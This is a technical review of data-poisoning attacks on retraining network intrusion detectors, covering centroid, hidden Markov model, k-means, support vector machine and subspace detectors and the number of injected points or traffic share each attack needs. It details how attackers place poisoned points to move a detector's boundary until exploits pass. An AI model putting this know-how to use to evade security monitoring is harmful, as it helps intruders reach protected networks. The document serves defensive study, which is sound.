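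In two dimensions, 100 points cover a disc fairly densely, so any new point has a close neighbour, and replacing that neighbour hardly moves the mean. The typical width of a cell, as a fraction of the whole ball, is proportional to (1/n) to the power 1/d, where n is the number of points and d is the number of dimensions. For 100 points that factor is 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.63 in ten and 0.95 in a hundred, so in high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away. The attacker can often find a stored point that lies well behind the mean and whose cell reaches far forward, and replacing it gains more than the one radius that average-out allows.

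Network data usually have many features, but a detector may effectively use far fewer dimensions. Kloft and Laskov proved that some best attack always lies within the directions spanned by the training points and the line to the target, so with n training points, at most n + 1 dimensions matter. For a sample of 1,000 web requests, they found that 250 dimensions captured 99% of the variation, which is still enough for an attack on nearest-out to proceed about as fast as one on average-out.

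### Near and distant targets

The two formulas give very different results for some targets and nearly the same results for others. The numbers below assume 1,000 training points and retraining after every injection.

| Displacement needed (D) | All data kept: n(eᴰ − 1) | Fixed window, average-out: nD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 6.4 |

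For small D, eᴰ − 1 is almost equal to D, so the number of points the attacker needs grows almost linearly. The attack ends before the injected points make up much of the training set. The difference between exponential and linear growth matters more as D increases, so a long memory protects mainly against distant targets and adds little protection against an intrusion just outside the boundary.

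Real intrusions can lie very close to the detector's boundary. Kloft and Laskov measured the distance for 20 web exploits, which are inputs that make vulnerable web software run code of the sender's choosing. The nearest was an overflow in the ALT-N WebAdmin program, at 0.058 radii beyond the boundary, and the farthest was an exploit for Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, at 0.179. With 1,000 training points, keeping all the data would raise the number of poisoned points needed from 58 to 60 for the nearest exploit and from 179 to 196 for the farthest. Both increases are less than 10%, and the operator would give up the detector's ability to adapt to get them.

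These short distances partly reflect how the detector represented requests. Each feature recorded a sequence of three bytes, and Kloft and Laskov scaled every feature vector to length 1 because large differences in request length otherwise made the detector inaccurate. Vectors of length 1 with no negative entries cannot lie more than √2, or about 1.41, from their mean, so a target at D = 3 is possible here only if the radius is below about 0.35. Another choice of features might put the same exploits much farther out, and the protection from a long memory would then matter more.

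Kloft and Laskov suggest a larger window as a compromise. Doubling the window size n doubles the number of points the attacker needs at any distance, but the detector also takes twice as long to adapt to a legitimate change in the data.

### The full-control test on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web traffic recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany. From 145,069 requests, averaging 489 bytes, they drew 2,950 at random as normal data. For malicious data, they ran the 20 exploits in a virtual network using the Metasploit testing framework and obtained 69 examples. They adjusted incidental features of these examples, such as web addresses, to resemble the normal requests, so that the detector could not use those features to pick out the exploits. Before the attack, the detector scored 0.987 out of 1 on a measure of how well it caught exploits while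 flagging less than 1% of normal requests.

In Kloft and Laskov's full-control test, the attacker supplied all the new data. They gave the detector a window of 250 normal requests, set its radius for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and used the nearest-out rule because they considered the other rules trivially easy to attack. They took one example of each exploit as the target and injected points until the detector accepted it. All 20 attacks succeeded. The attacker had to overwrite 2% to 35% of the window, or 5 to about 88 requests, according to the final version of the study, published in 2012. The 2010 preprint gave the lower end as 0%, and the short conference version, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), gave only the upper figure.

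The displacement grew linearly, as in the simulations, but at about half the rate of average-out. With 250 dimensions, the theory had predicted roughly the full rate. Kloft and Laskov attribute the shortfall to the approximations needed for real data. An injected point had to have length 1 like every other request, which rules out the ideal position on the boundary. It also had to correspond to an actual string of bytes, and no efficient general method is known for finding the string that best matches a given set of features. These restrictions about doubled the number of points the attack needed but did not prevent it.

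The upper figure agrees with the measured distances. At half the average-out rate, the farthest exploit, at 0.179 radii, should require the attacker to replace about 36% of the window. The lower figure agrees less well, since 0.058 radii should require about 12%. But the distances are medians for each type of exploit, and the test used a single example of each, some of which probably lay much closer to the boundary.

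## The cost when honest traffic also enters the training set

A detector on a live network keeps receiving honest traffic during an attack, and the honest points pull the centroid back towards where it started. This pull gets stronger as the centroid moves away. If the attacker supplies a fixed fraction of the new data, the centroid on average moves no farther than the distance at which this pull balances the attacker's push. The attacker cannot reach targets beyond that distance, however many points they send.

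### How honest points pull the mean back

Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector with a fixed window of n points and the average-out rule, under which each new point replaces a copy of the current mean. Each new training point comes from the attacker with probability ν, the attacker's share of the traffic. Honest points vary around a fixed average, m₀, which is the mean before the attack. The model initially assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, wherever the boundary has moved.

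The best injected point is still the one on the boundary in the direction of the target, because its position has no effect on what honest users send. It raises the relative displacement D by 1/n. An honest point lies on average at m₀, which is D radii behind the current mean, so it lowers D by D/n on average. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + [ν − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)] / n

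where E stands for the average over many runs and i counts all new training points, honest and injected. Starting from D = 0, the solution is

E(Dᵢ) = (1 − cᵢ) · ν/(1 − ν), where cᵢ = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ

Because the factor cᵢ starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, the expected displacement rises quickly at first and then levels off at ν/(1 − ν) radii. In expectation, an attacker who supplies 5% of the new data can move the mean by at most 0.053 radii, one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25 radii, and one who supplies half can move it by a full radius. The displacement is unbounded only if the attacker supplies all the new data.

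A detector that drops its oldest point has the same ceiling. Once its mean has settled, a fraction ν of the window consists of injected points one radius ahead of the mean, and the rest average m₀. That gives D = ν(1 + D), so D = ν/(1 − ν). Kloft and Laskov did not prove a ceiling for the nearest-out rule.

A simulation to check the formula used a traffic share of 5%, a window of 100,000 points and honest data spread evenly over a circle. The average displacement in ten runs stayed close to the predicted curve over 500,000 new points.

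### A share instead of a count

On average, the attacker can reach a target at displacement D only if the ceiling is higher than D, which means that

ν > D / (1 + D)

The right-hand side is the critical share. To exceed it, the attacker has to send more than D injected points for every honest one. In the earlier one-feature example, with the target at D = 0.5, the attacker would have to supply more than a third of the new data.

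Above the critical share, a finite number of points can still force a misclassification, but that number depends heavily on the share. The table shows when the expected displacement reaches 0.179 radii in a window of 1,000 points. This displacement equals the distance of the farthest of the 20 web exploits, which targets the WebDAV component of IIS 5.0.

| Attacker's share | Ceiling on D | New training points needed | Injected points among them |
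|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 179 | 179 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 394 | 197 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 1,573 | 315 |
| 16% | 0.190 | 3,343 | 535 |
| 15.5% | 0.183 | 4,404 | 683 |
| 15% | 0.176 | Never reached | No number is enough |

The number of points the attacker must inject less than doubles as the attacker's share of the traffic entering the training set falls from 100% to 20%. It then rises without limit as the share approaches the critical value of 15.2%. A statement that this detector withstands 535 injected points would therefore mean little unless it also gave the attacker's share.

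The ceiling does not depend on the window size, so a larger window raises the counts in the table but makes no additional target safe. A detector that keeps all its data has the same ceiling, because a growing training set reduces the effect of honest and injected points equally. Attacks on such a detector take much longer, however. With a share of 16% and 1,000 original points, the attack on WebDAV would take about 27,000 new training points instead of 3,343.

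The ceiling also applies to the average displacement, so a single run can exceed it by luck. Kloft and Laskov proved an upper limit on the variance of the displacement. For a window of 1,000 and a share of 14%, the standard deviation can be as high as about 0.026 radii once the mean has settled. The ceiling at that share is 0.163 radii, which is 0.016 short of the WebDAV target. The proof therefore does not rule out a lucky success, and a persistent attacker gets many chances at one. With a window of 100,000, the limit on the standard deviation falls to 0.0026 radii, which makes the critical share a much more reliable threshold.

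### When honest points fall outside the boundary

A detector with an admission rule does not train on honest points that it flags. As the mean moves towards the target, the boundary on the far side moves with it, and honest points there begin to fall outside. These points pulled the mean back hardest, so losing them speeds up the attack.

Suppose a detector has one feature, and honest readings are spread evenly over the range it accepts at the start. If it went on accepting all of them, an attacker with 10% of the new data could move the mean 0.11 radii. With the admission rule, the balance lies at 0.25 radii instead. At displacement D, the detector accepts a fraction 1 − D/2 of the honest readings, and their average is D/2 behind the mean. Their pull is therefore

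(1 − ν)(1 − D/2)(D/2)

which is never more than (1 − ν)/4. An attacker with more than 20% of the data always outweighs it and can move the mean any distance. An even spread is a severe case because it puts many readings close to the boundary.

However, this kind of attack is easy to notice. When the mean in the example has moved 0.25 radii, the detector flags nearly 13% of honest traffic. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit, α, on the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds α, the system loads an earlier safe state and temporarily stops updating.

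While the limit holds, at most a fraction α of honest points is missing from the pull. Each missing point lies no more than one radius behind m₀, so leaving them out moves the honest contribution forward by at most α radii. The ceiling then becomes

E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With α = 0 this is the earlier ceiling. For ν = 0.14 and α = 0.005, the top is 0.1443 and the bottom 0.8557, so the mean can move 0.169 radii on average, compared with 0.163 if the detector accepted every honest point. Solving for ν gives the share up to which the guarantee holds:

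(D/(1 + D) − α) / (1 − α)

For WebDAV, a limit of 0.5% lowers it from 15.2% to 14.8%.

If α is too low, updating will be off most of the time, and if it is too high, an attack can go unnoticed. To find a workable value, Kloft and Laskov mixed ordinary web requests with injected points aimed at WebDAV and measured false alarms on 500 separate requests. They recorded the highest rate over 10,000 new points in ten runs, for a range of traffic mixes, and concluded that setting α to 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. The measurement was coarse, since one false alarm in 500 requests is 0.2%.

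### Critical shares for 20 web exploits

Kloft and Laskov calculated the critical share for each of the 20 exploits in their web data. They drew 1,000 normal requests, set the radius to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and took the median distance of each exploit beyond the boundary. The results varied very little over ten repetitions.

| Exploit | Distance beyond the boundary (radii) | Critical share |
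|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| Barracuda | 0.073 | 6.8% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Pajax | 0.107 | 9.7% |
| eDirectory | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

The other 13 exploits lie between the last two rows. Kloft and Laskov summarised the range as 5% to 20% of traffic, but none of their exploits needs more than 15.2%. The shares come from the simpler formula, D/(1 + D). With a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the guarantee for ALT-N WebAdmin would hold only up to 5.0%.

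They then simulated attacks on the average-out detector, targeting WebDAV with attacker shares of 5%, 10%, 14% and 16%. The formula predicted success above 15.2%. The attack succeeded at 16% but never reached the required displacement at 14%. Each run lasted ten times the window size, by which time the expected displacement is almost at its ceiling, so longer runs would barely have raised it. For ALT-N WebAdmin, where the predicted share was 5.5%, the attack succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

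These results place the true thresholds within about a percentage point of the predictions, but they test the formula more than its assumptions. The simulation drew its honest requests repeatedly from a fixed set of 500, the same pool used for the original training data, so the honest mean could not drift.

### Assumptions that overestimate the attacker

The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the current mean and radius. A real attacker would have to estimate them, and a misplaced point either moves the mean less toward the attacker's target or falls outside the boundary and never enters training. The calculated critical share is therefore lower than the share a real attacker would need, which makes it a conservative estimate for the defender.

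Ignorance may not hinder the attacker much, however. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, constructed near-optimal attacks for an attacker who knows neither the future training data nor its distribution. Their attacker could alter arriving data, which the attacker of a centroid detector cannot do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, did not limit what the attacker knows, reasoning that someone with enough side knowledge can infer a model's hidden parameters by querying it.

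The attacker's ability to produce the ideal point probably matters more. If the restrictions that halved the attack's progress in the full-control test had the same effect here, they would also halve the ceiling, and the critical share would rise from 15.2% to about 26% for WebDAV and from 5.5% to about 10% for ALT-N WebAdmin. The attack loses this progress because of the current methods of building requests, so a defender who relied on the higher figures would be assuming that nobody finds a better method.

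### Scarce honest traffic

Other assumptions behind the guarantee favour the defender, including a steady supply of honest points, which the operator doesn't control. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5% to 20% of the traffic at a highly visible site would probably be exorbitantly expensive. At a site with a million honest requests a day, an attacker would need to inject more than 58,000 requests a day for the nearest exploit and 179,000 for the farthest.

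Their own dataset came from a much quieter site, with about 14,500 requests a day. At that rate, the attacker would need about 840 requests a day for ALT-N WebAdmin and 2,600 for WebDAV, fewer than two a minute in either case. On an internal server with 1,000 requests a day, 58 would be enough for ALT-N WebAdmin and 179 for WebDAV.

The attacker's average daily share of traffic can also be misleading, because a window of 1,000 requests covers less than two hours at the dataset's rate. The detector is affected by the attacker's share over the last few hours. An attacker who injects points at a constant rate has a larger share at night, when honest users send fewer requests. A window spanning several days would even this out, but the detector would adapt more slowly.

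The operator also cannot directly observe the attacker's share of the traffic, because injected points look normal. An operator who knows the critical share therefore knows how much control would be dangerous, but not whether anyone has it. Kloft and Laskov call a limit on traffic share a passive protection for this reason, and recommend the false-alarm limit as an active one.

### An uncertain false-alarm rate

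The bound assumes the false-alarm rate is known, but in practice someone has to decide which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until the estimate of that rate is reliable. At 14,500 requests a day, the standard error of a rate near 0.5% is about 0.06 percentage points, which is precise enough to enforce the limit. At 1,000 requests a day, it is about 0.22 points, and five false alarms would put the system right at the limit. Sites with little traffic therefore have both a weaker pull from honest traffic and a less reliable estimate of when to stop updating.

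The proof also requires honest traffic to be symmetric around its mean along the line to the target, so that a reset does not itself move the mean towards the target. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that this can fail for detectors with certain kernels, though their bounds held up well on the web data. The reset is safe only if the stored state is clean, and the analysis assumes that the original training data contained no injected points.

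### Honest traffic that drifts

The assumption that honest traffic has a stable mean is the hardest to reconcile with the reasons for retraining, but it remains common in theoretical work. Bose and colleagues likewise assume that each arriving point is poisoned with a fixed probability, and they prove limits on how far an adaptive attacker can move an estimated mean, but their honest data also comes from a distribution that does not change.

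If honest traffic drifts towards the target by δ radii, the ceiling rises by the same amount, to ν/(1 − ν) + δ, because honest points now pull towards a place closer to the target. A drift of 0.05 radii towards WebDAV lowers the critical share from 15.2% to 11.4%. The same drift towards ALT-N WebAdmin lowers it from 5.5% to 0.8%, and slightly more would make the detector accept that exploit without any attack. An equal drift away from WebDAV protects the detector by raising the critical share to 18.6%, but the operator cannot count on this because an attacker who tracks the model can wait for a favourable drift.

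Drift also interferes with the false-alarm limit. *IDSMorph* (2026) points out that legitimate traffic can set off false alarms when it moves away from what a detector has learned, and *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) says that even subtle shifts often cause a sharp rise. A limit of 0.5% could therefore stop updates when nobody is attacking, just when the detector most needs to adapt. Loading the earlier state would make matters worse, because the old mean is even farther from current traffic. If the operator raises the limit to allow for drift, the guaranteed share falls by nearly the same number of percentage points. A limit of 5% would reduce it to 10.7% for WebDAV and 0.5% for ALT-N WebAdmin.

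## Air Force experiments comparing detectors by attack cost

The formulas for the centroid detector do not apply to detectors that describe normal traffic in other ways, so researchers have to find out by experiment how many poisoned points an attack on those needs. BAE Systems did this between September 2013 and November 2015 in Thutmose, its project for the Air Force Research Laboratory. With 1,000 training points and the same target, the attack took 545 injected points against a centroid detector and six against a hidden Markov model. The engineers never managed to shift another detector, McPAD, far enough to accept an intrusion.

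### Aim and assumptions

BAE Systems expected learning detectors to become common on operational networks and wanted a general way to measure how easily an attacker could shift them. After consulting two literature surveys, it chose four fairly simple and widely used kinds of detector: the centroid detector, the hidden Markov model, the one-class support vector machine and the k-means detector. The engineers ran out of time to test neural networks, decision trees and other common methods.

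The fully informed attacker described earlier represents the worst case for the defender, an insider or an intruder who has already reached the internal network. This attacker also supplies all the new data, so no honest traffic offsets the attack's effect on the model. The engineers planned to relax these assumptions one by one, but their final report still lists attackers with less knowledge as future research.

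Most measurements were Monte Carlo simulations, which repeated the greedy attack on many random training sets and averaged the counts.

### Colours and a hidden Markov model

In a hidden Markov model, each hidden state produces symbols with its own probabilities. Training adjusts these probabilities, and those of moving between states, to make the training sequences likely. The score of a new sequence is the probability that the model would produce it.

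Nelson, Corbin and Blowers (2014) presented the project's first results in *Evaluating data distribution and drift vulnerabilities of machine learning algorithms*. (Kevin Nelson of BAE Systems is not the Nelson who analysed the centroid detector at Berkeley.) They used colours instead of network traffic because colours are easy to generate and picture. They drew the red, green and blue values of the training colours from the bell curve around 127 described earlier, so very bright and very dark values were rare.

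The model had three hidden states and flagged any colour whose probability was below 9 × 10⁻⁹. The targets were green-yellow (173, 255, 47), with an average initial score of 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹, and goldenrod (255, 193, 37), which scored about a ninth of that. The table gives the average effort as a percentage of the original training set.

| Target | Any point allowed | Points must look normal | Ratio |
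|---|---|---|---|
| Green-yellow | 0.37% | 0.62% | 1.7 |
| Goldenrod | 0.73% | 1.10% | 1.5 |

The 2014 paper overstates the effect of the admission rule. Its text says that the rule "nearly doubles" the attacker's effort and its summary table says "at least doubles", but the ratios are only about 1.7 and 1.5. With the rule in force, the researchers left out training sets on which the target scored zero, so the targets started with slightly higher scores. The ratios might have been larger if the researchers had selected training sets the same way in both cases. The averages also came from only ten trials per training-set size without the rule and five with it.

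### Why a few points are enough

BAE Systems observed that the model's scores depend largely on how often each symbol occurs in the training data, and a rough calculation on that basis reproduces much of the result. If the order of the three numbers is ignored, a colour's score is about the product of their frequencies. Of green-yellow's three numbers, 173 makes up about 0.41% of all values in the training data, 47 about 0.038%, and 255 about 0.001%, assuming that the software recorded every draw above 255 as 255. The product is 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, close to the measured score. For goldenrod, the calculation gives 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and the measured score was 1.75 × 10⁻¹².

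Green-yellow scores so low mainly because one of its values is almost absent from the training data. Raising the frequencies of 255 and 47 to about 0.15% each brings the product above the threshold. If the attacker can inject any points, this takes about 0.26% of the training set's size, compared with 0.49% for goldenrod. The experiment required almost 1.5 times as many points as calculated, but goldenrod took about twice as many as green-yellow in both cases.

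Some of the gap probably comes from the search. The 2014 experiments used particle swarm optimisation, in which candidate points move through the space towards the best positions found so far. The researchers used only 20 candidates and 20 steps. BAE Systems later concluded that this kind of search suits hidden Markov models poorly, because these models don't use distance between points. They treat 254 and 255 as unrelated symbols, so a candidate that contains 254 doesn't help with a target that contains 255.

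The calculation also explains why the effort stayed at a roughly constant percentage of the training set as the set grew. It depends only on the frequencies, and raising a frequency by the same amount in a set twice as large takes twice as many points. In a separate test, the researchers measured the most that one injected point could add to the target's score, and it was almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of training points.

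### One target, three detectors

For the final report, BAE Systems compared three detectors on 1,000 training colours, with green-yellow as the target and the admission rule in force. It ran a method tailored to each detector and four general-purpose searches.

- **Simulated annealing** makes random changes to a candidate point. Early in the search it sometimes accepts a worse candidate, which helps it to avoid getting stuck.
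- **A genetic algorithm** combines and mutates the better members of a population, here 50 candidates over 500 rounds.
- **A genetic algorithm with score reuse** gives similar candidates the same score, so that it does not have to retrain the detector for each one.
- **The Nelder–Mead method** keeps a small group of candidates and repeatedly replaces the worst.

| Search method | Centroid | K-means | Hidden Markov model |
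|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the detector | 545 | 13 | 6 |
| Simulated annealing | 578 | 13 | 10 |
| Genetic with score reuse | 604 | 360 | 6 |
| Genetic | 683 | 161 | 6 |
| Nelder–Mead | 839 | 180 | 7 |

In the published results, the tailored method for the hidden Markov model is labeled as the centroid method, probably by mistake. The method developed for hidden Markov models builds injected points from symbols that are common in the target and rare in the training data. If the model flags a point, the method replaces some of its symbols with very common ones.

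The count of six agrees with the 2014 average of 0.62%, but it may describe an unusual case. The admission rule probably keeps an attacker from reaching green-yellow if 255 never occurs in the training data. Only about 3% of random 1,000-colour training sets would contain a 255, assuming that the software recorded higher draws as 255. BAE Systems used one training set for the whole comparison, so either that set was among the 3% or the later software handled unseen values differently. If the model behaved as it did in 2014, an attacker would need about six points on a few training sets and could not succeed on the rest.

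### Checking the centroid count

The centroid result can be compared with the earlier formula, n(eᴰ − 1), where D is the target's distance beyond the boundary, measured in radii. BAE Systems did not report the radius, so it has to be inferred by applying the formula to the published count.

Green-yellow lies about 158 units from the training mean of (127, 127, 127). With 1,000 training points, an attack that needs 545 poisoned points corresponds to D = ln(1.545), or 0.435. The radius would then be 158/1.435, or about 110. A detector with that radius would flag about 0.4% of normal colours, which is a reasonable setting.

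Some radius would fit almost any count, so the agreement shows only that the experiment and the theory are compatible. The calculation is more useful for showing how much the threshold matters. With a radius of 121, which flags 0.1% of normal colours, the attack would take about 355 points, while with a radius of 101, which flags 1%, it would take about 754. An ordinary change in the false-alarm rate can therefore double the number of points needed for the same algorithm, data and target.

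### Clusters make smaller targets

The k-means detector extends the centroid detector to data with several centres. It divides the training points into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each point to the nearest centre, moving each centre to the mean of its points, and repeating until the clusters stop changing. It then draws a boundary around each centre so that a set percentage of the training points falls inside. A new point counts as normal if it lies within the boundary of its nearest cluster.

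An attacker needs to move only the cluster nearest to the target. BAE Systems placed each injected point on that cluster's boundary in the direction of the target, as in the centroid attack, but needed only 13 points rather than the centroid attack's 545, probably because each cluster holds only part of the data. The published results do not give the number of clusters, but if the nearest one held 100 of the 1,000 points, 13 injections could move its mean by about 0.12 of its radius. The same injections would move the mean of a centroid detector holding all 1,000 points by about 0.013 of its radius.

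The genetic algorithm with score reuse needed 360 points against k-means and 604 against the centroid detector, which makes k-means look more than half as resistant. With the tailored methods, attacking k-means takes only about a fortieth of the effort of attacking the centroid detector. The genetic algorithm with score reuse also took more than 32 hours on k-means, while the tailored method took about half a second. The general-purpose searches may have done poorly because k-means can settle into different clusters each time it retrains, which would make it hard to tell whether a candidate had helped.

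Later researchers have looked for faster ways to find attacks on clustering. *Sonic* (2024) describes a genetic search that uses knowledge of the clustering algorithm's internals to handle larger datasets. Its attacker slightly alters existing samples instead of adding new ones, so its results do not show how many points an attacker would need to inject.

### Support vector machines on colours

Perdisci, Gu and Lee, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, explain the one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data from normal examples alone. It compares a new point z with the training points using a similarity function K, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they get farther apart. The detector accepts z if

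w₁K(x₁, z) + … + wₙK(xₙ, z) ≥ ρ

The weights add up to 1. Training sets the weights and the threshold ρ together, so that roughly a chosen fraction C of the training points falls outside the boundary. Most weights are zero, and only the points with non-zero weights, called support vectors, determine the boundary.

BAE Systems took the support vector nearest to the target and placed each injected point on the line between them, as close to the target as the detector would accept. On the colours data, this attack needed far fewer points than the attack on the centroid detector. The gap between the algorithms was so large that the engineers plotted the attack efforts on a logarithmic scale.

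The way these detectors assign weights may account for much of the difference. In Perdisci and colleagues' optimisation, no weight can exceed 1/(Cn). With n = 1,000 training points and C = 1%, one injected point could carry up to a tenth of the total weight, whereas each point in a centroid detector carries about a thousandth. However, an injected point has this influence only if it becomes a support vector. BAE Systems also tried an attack that chose points by their position in the space created by the similarity function, but the detector gave those points no weight, so they had almost no effect.

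### Harder targets, larger training sets and different settings

The engineers then kept the training-set size fixed and attacked a wide range of colours. For the centroid detector, colours farther from the mean needed more poisoned points, as the formula predicts. For the hidden Markov model, colours with lower initial probabilities needed more poisoned points. The pattern was weak for the support vector machine, partly because many of its initial scores rounded to zero, which hid any differences between those targets.

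How much harder one target is than another can also depend on the detector. Goldenrod lies about 170 units from the mean colour, so with the inferred radius of 110, the centroid formula gives about 720 attack points, a third more than for green-yellow. Against the hidden Markov model, an attacker who could add anything needed twice as many points for goldenrod as for green-yellow.

For all three algorithms in the 2015 comparison, the number of points the attacker needed to inject grew linearly with the size of the training set. For a centroid detector with a fixed radius, this follows from the formula, which is proportional to n. BAE Systems concluded that a larger training set helps the defender, but noted that the operator has to weigh this against the cost of collecting and training on more data.

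The team also tested four versions of the centroid detector on four colours. The threshold was either fixed or recalculated so that a set percentage of the training data counted as normal. The detector either kept all its data or replaced an old point whenever a new one arrived. The version that had a fixed threshold and kept all its data took the attacker the most effort.

This agrees with the theory for both settings. For green-yellow, at the inferred D of 0.435, the formula gives 435 points for a detector that replaces a copy of the mean, compared with 545 for one that keeps everything. Recalculating the threshold can make a bigger difference, as in the earlier worked example, where it cut the number of points needed from seven to three. The most resistant version is also the slowest to adapt, which is a disadvantage on a changing network.

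### Attacks on HMMPayl

BAE Systems used open-source detectors for its tests on network data. SuStorID, which uses hidden Markov models to protect web services, crashed so often during training that it produced few results. The engineers had more success with HMMPayl, which inspects the payload of each packet sent to a web server, the part that carries content such as a browser's request.

The detector in *HMMPayl* (Ariu and Giacinto, 2010) slides a window over the payload one byte at a time, cutting it into short, overlapping sequences. Several hidden Markov models score each sequence. Each model averages its scores over the payload, and a simple rule combines the averages, for example by taking the lowest. Many intrusions contain executable code with non-printable bytes. Normal web requests contain few such bytes, so the models give them probabilities near zero. An attack on HMMPayl can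 therefore work much like the attack on colours, by making rare symbols more common in the training data.

BAE Systems trained HMMPayl on DARPA'99, a public dataset of simulated traffic that was already old and heavily criticised. The engineers argued that the criticism mainly concerned measurements of accuracy, while they only needed suitable traffic and an intrusion that the detector flagged. That is a fair defence of the procedure, but the percentages may not apply to a real website because the injection effort depends on which bytes normal traffic contains. Ariu and Giacinto found real requests to two university websites harder to model than the simulated ones.

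| Target | Training payloads | Injection effort |
|---|---|---|
| One intrusion made up of seven payloads | Several sizes | 0.486% on average |
| Single payloads from the same collection of intrusions | 15,000 | At most 15 points (0.1%) |
| Single payloads from a more varied collection | 500 | Median 21 points (4.2%), mean 36.5 (7.3%), maximum 254 (50.8%) |

The seven-payload intrusion was the overflow attack on a Microsoft web server described earlier. 0.486% of the 15,000 training payloads is about 73 points, almost five times the most that any single payload needed. An intrusion that has to get several payloads past the detector can thus require many more poisoned points than its most difficult payload would alone.

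The figures for single payloads are very low partly because of the choice of targets. The engineers found that the flagged payloads in the first collection were very similar, and many consisted mostly of the same two bytes repeated. An attacker could get such a payload accepted just by making two symbols more common. The second collection was newer and more varied, and its median effort, as a percentage, was more than 40 times the maximum for the first. If effort grows in proportion to training-set size, then size does not explain the increase.

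Even within the second collection, some payloads passed after one injected point, while the hardest took 254, more than half the size of the original training set. The mean of 36.5 is well above the median because a few payloads required very many points. An attacker who can choose among several intrusions would pick one that requires few, so the minimum may matter more to an operator than the mean or the median.

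These results also suggest that hidden Markov models are not always far easier to shift than centroid detectors, despite the impression given by the colour tests. In Kloft and Laskov's full-control test on web exploits, a centroid detector accepted its targets after the attacker had replaced 2% to 35% of its stored requests. The range for HMMPayl on the varied collection was wider, from 0.2% to 50.8%, although the data, targets and retraining rules were different.

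All the HMMPayl counts come from the tailored method, so it is unclear how far a better search could reduce them. A genetic search was too slow to check this, taking about 26 hours to generate five injected points with only 200 training packets.

HMMPayl's use of several models did not prevent these attacks. Ariu, Tronci and Giacinto, in *HMMpayl*, say they combined models partly to make the detector harder to evade, but poisoning, unlike evasion, changes the models themselves. All the models in HMMPayl train on the same data and differ only in their random starting values, so they all train on every injected point.

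*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a similar measure for backdoors, the saturation threshold, which is the lowest poisoning level at which the attack always succeeds. The experiments covered levels from 0.0005% to 1%, and some features allowed near-maximum success at the low end. These percentages are not injection efforts in the Thutmose sense, because a backdoor also needs a trigger in the later intrusion.

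### The failure to shift McPAD

McPAD also inspects web payloads, but it combines several one-class support vector machines, using a design by Perdisci and colleagues. Each machine counts pairs of bytes a fixed distance apart in the payload, and the distance differs for each machine. McPAD groups the 65,536 possible pairs into 160 features by default. An attacker has to make the payload look normal in several sets of features at once.

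BAE Systems first tried the tailored method that had worked on colours, but it failed. The general-purpose searches did little better. They often raised the target's score, but the threshold rose at least as fast, so McPAD kept flagging the target. In a one-class support vector machine, training sets the threshold along with the weights, so an injected point can affect both.

The engineers concluded that McPAD's methods appear to be relatively secure against adversarial drift. Their evidence is that none of their searches found a successful set of injected points, which does not rule one out. The tailored method had been developed on data from a bell curve, and the engineers said it did not carry over to network data. On the k-means detector, three of the four general-purpose searches had also needed at least 12 times as many points as simulated annealing or the tailored method.

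The result is still surprising because support vector machines had been much easier to shift than the centroid detector on colours. BAE Systems had only limited success even after reducing McPAD to one machine, so its use of several machines may not explain the result. Its protection may instead come from how it represents payloads or how its threshold moves, but the experiments did not separate these two effects.

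## Attack costs for subspace, support vector and neural network detectors

Researchers outside the Air Force project have seldom counted injected points. Those who poisoned a subspace detector measured the extra traffic they had to send. Most researchers studying support vector machines and classifiers trained on labelled data measure how much a given share of poisoned data raises the overall error rate, and work on neural networks often concerns backdoors. The work most similar to the Air Force measurements is by a doctoral student at Purdue University, who predicted how many points would hide a chosen anomaly from a one-class support vector machine and then tested the prediction.

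### What a subspace detector learns

The operator of a backbone network wants to detect floods such as denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a victim with traffic. It can easily measure the volume on each link, but every link carries flows between many pairs of cities, so a flood in one flow may not stand out. A subspace detector examines all the links together. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits the method to Lakhina and colleagues (2004).

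The main experiments used data from Abilene, the backbone of the US research network Internet2, which then had 12 nodes. The data record the traffic on 54 links every five minutes, with each direction counted as a separate link. A week of training data therefore consists of 2,016 points in 54 dimensions. The traffic on these links comes from 144 flows, one for each combination of entry and exit node.

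Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the training points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. On Abilene, the first four directions account for most of the variation, because a small number of flows dominate the links. These four directions form the normal subspace. The detector splits each new measurement y into a part that lies in this subspace and a remainder, called the residual. It flags y if the residual is too large:

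‖P(y − m)‖² > Q

Here m is the mean of the training points, P removes everything that lies in the normal subspace, and Q is a threshold calculated from the training residuals.

Unlike a centroid detector, a subspace detector accepts a point at any distance from the mean if it lies in a direction of normal variation. Each flow has a direction, determined by the links it crosses. An attacker who plans to flood one flow therefore tries to turn the subspace towards that flow's direction, so that less of the flood counts as residual.

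### How added noise turns the subspace

The detector chooses its directions by variance, so the attacker has to send extra traffic that varies, which the researchers call chaff. Steady extra traffic would achieve little.

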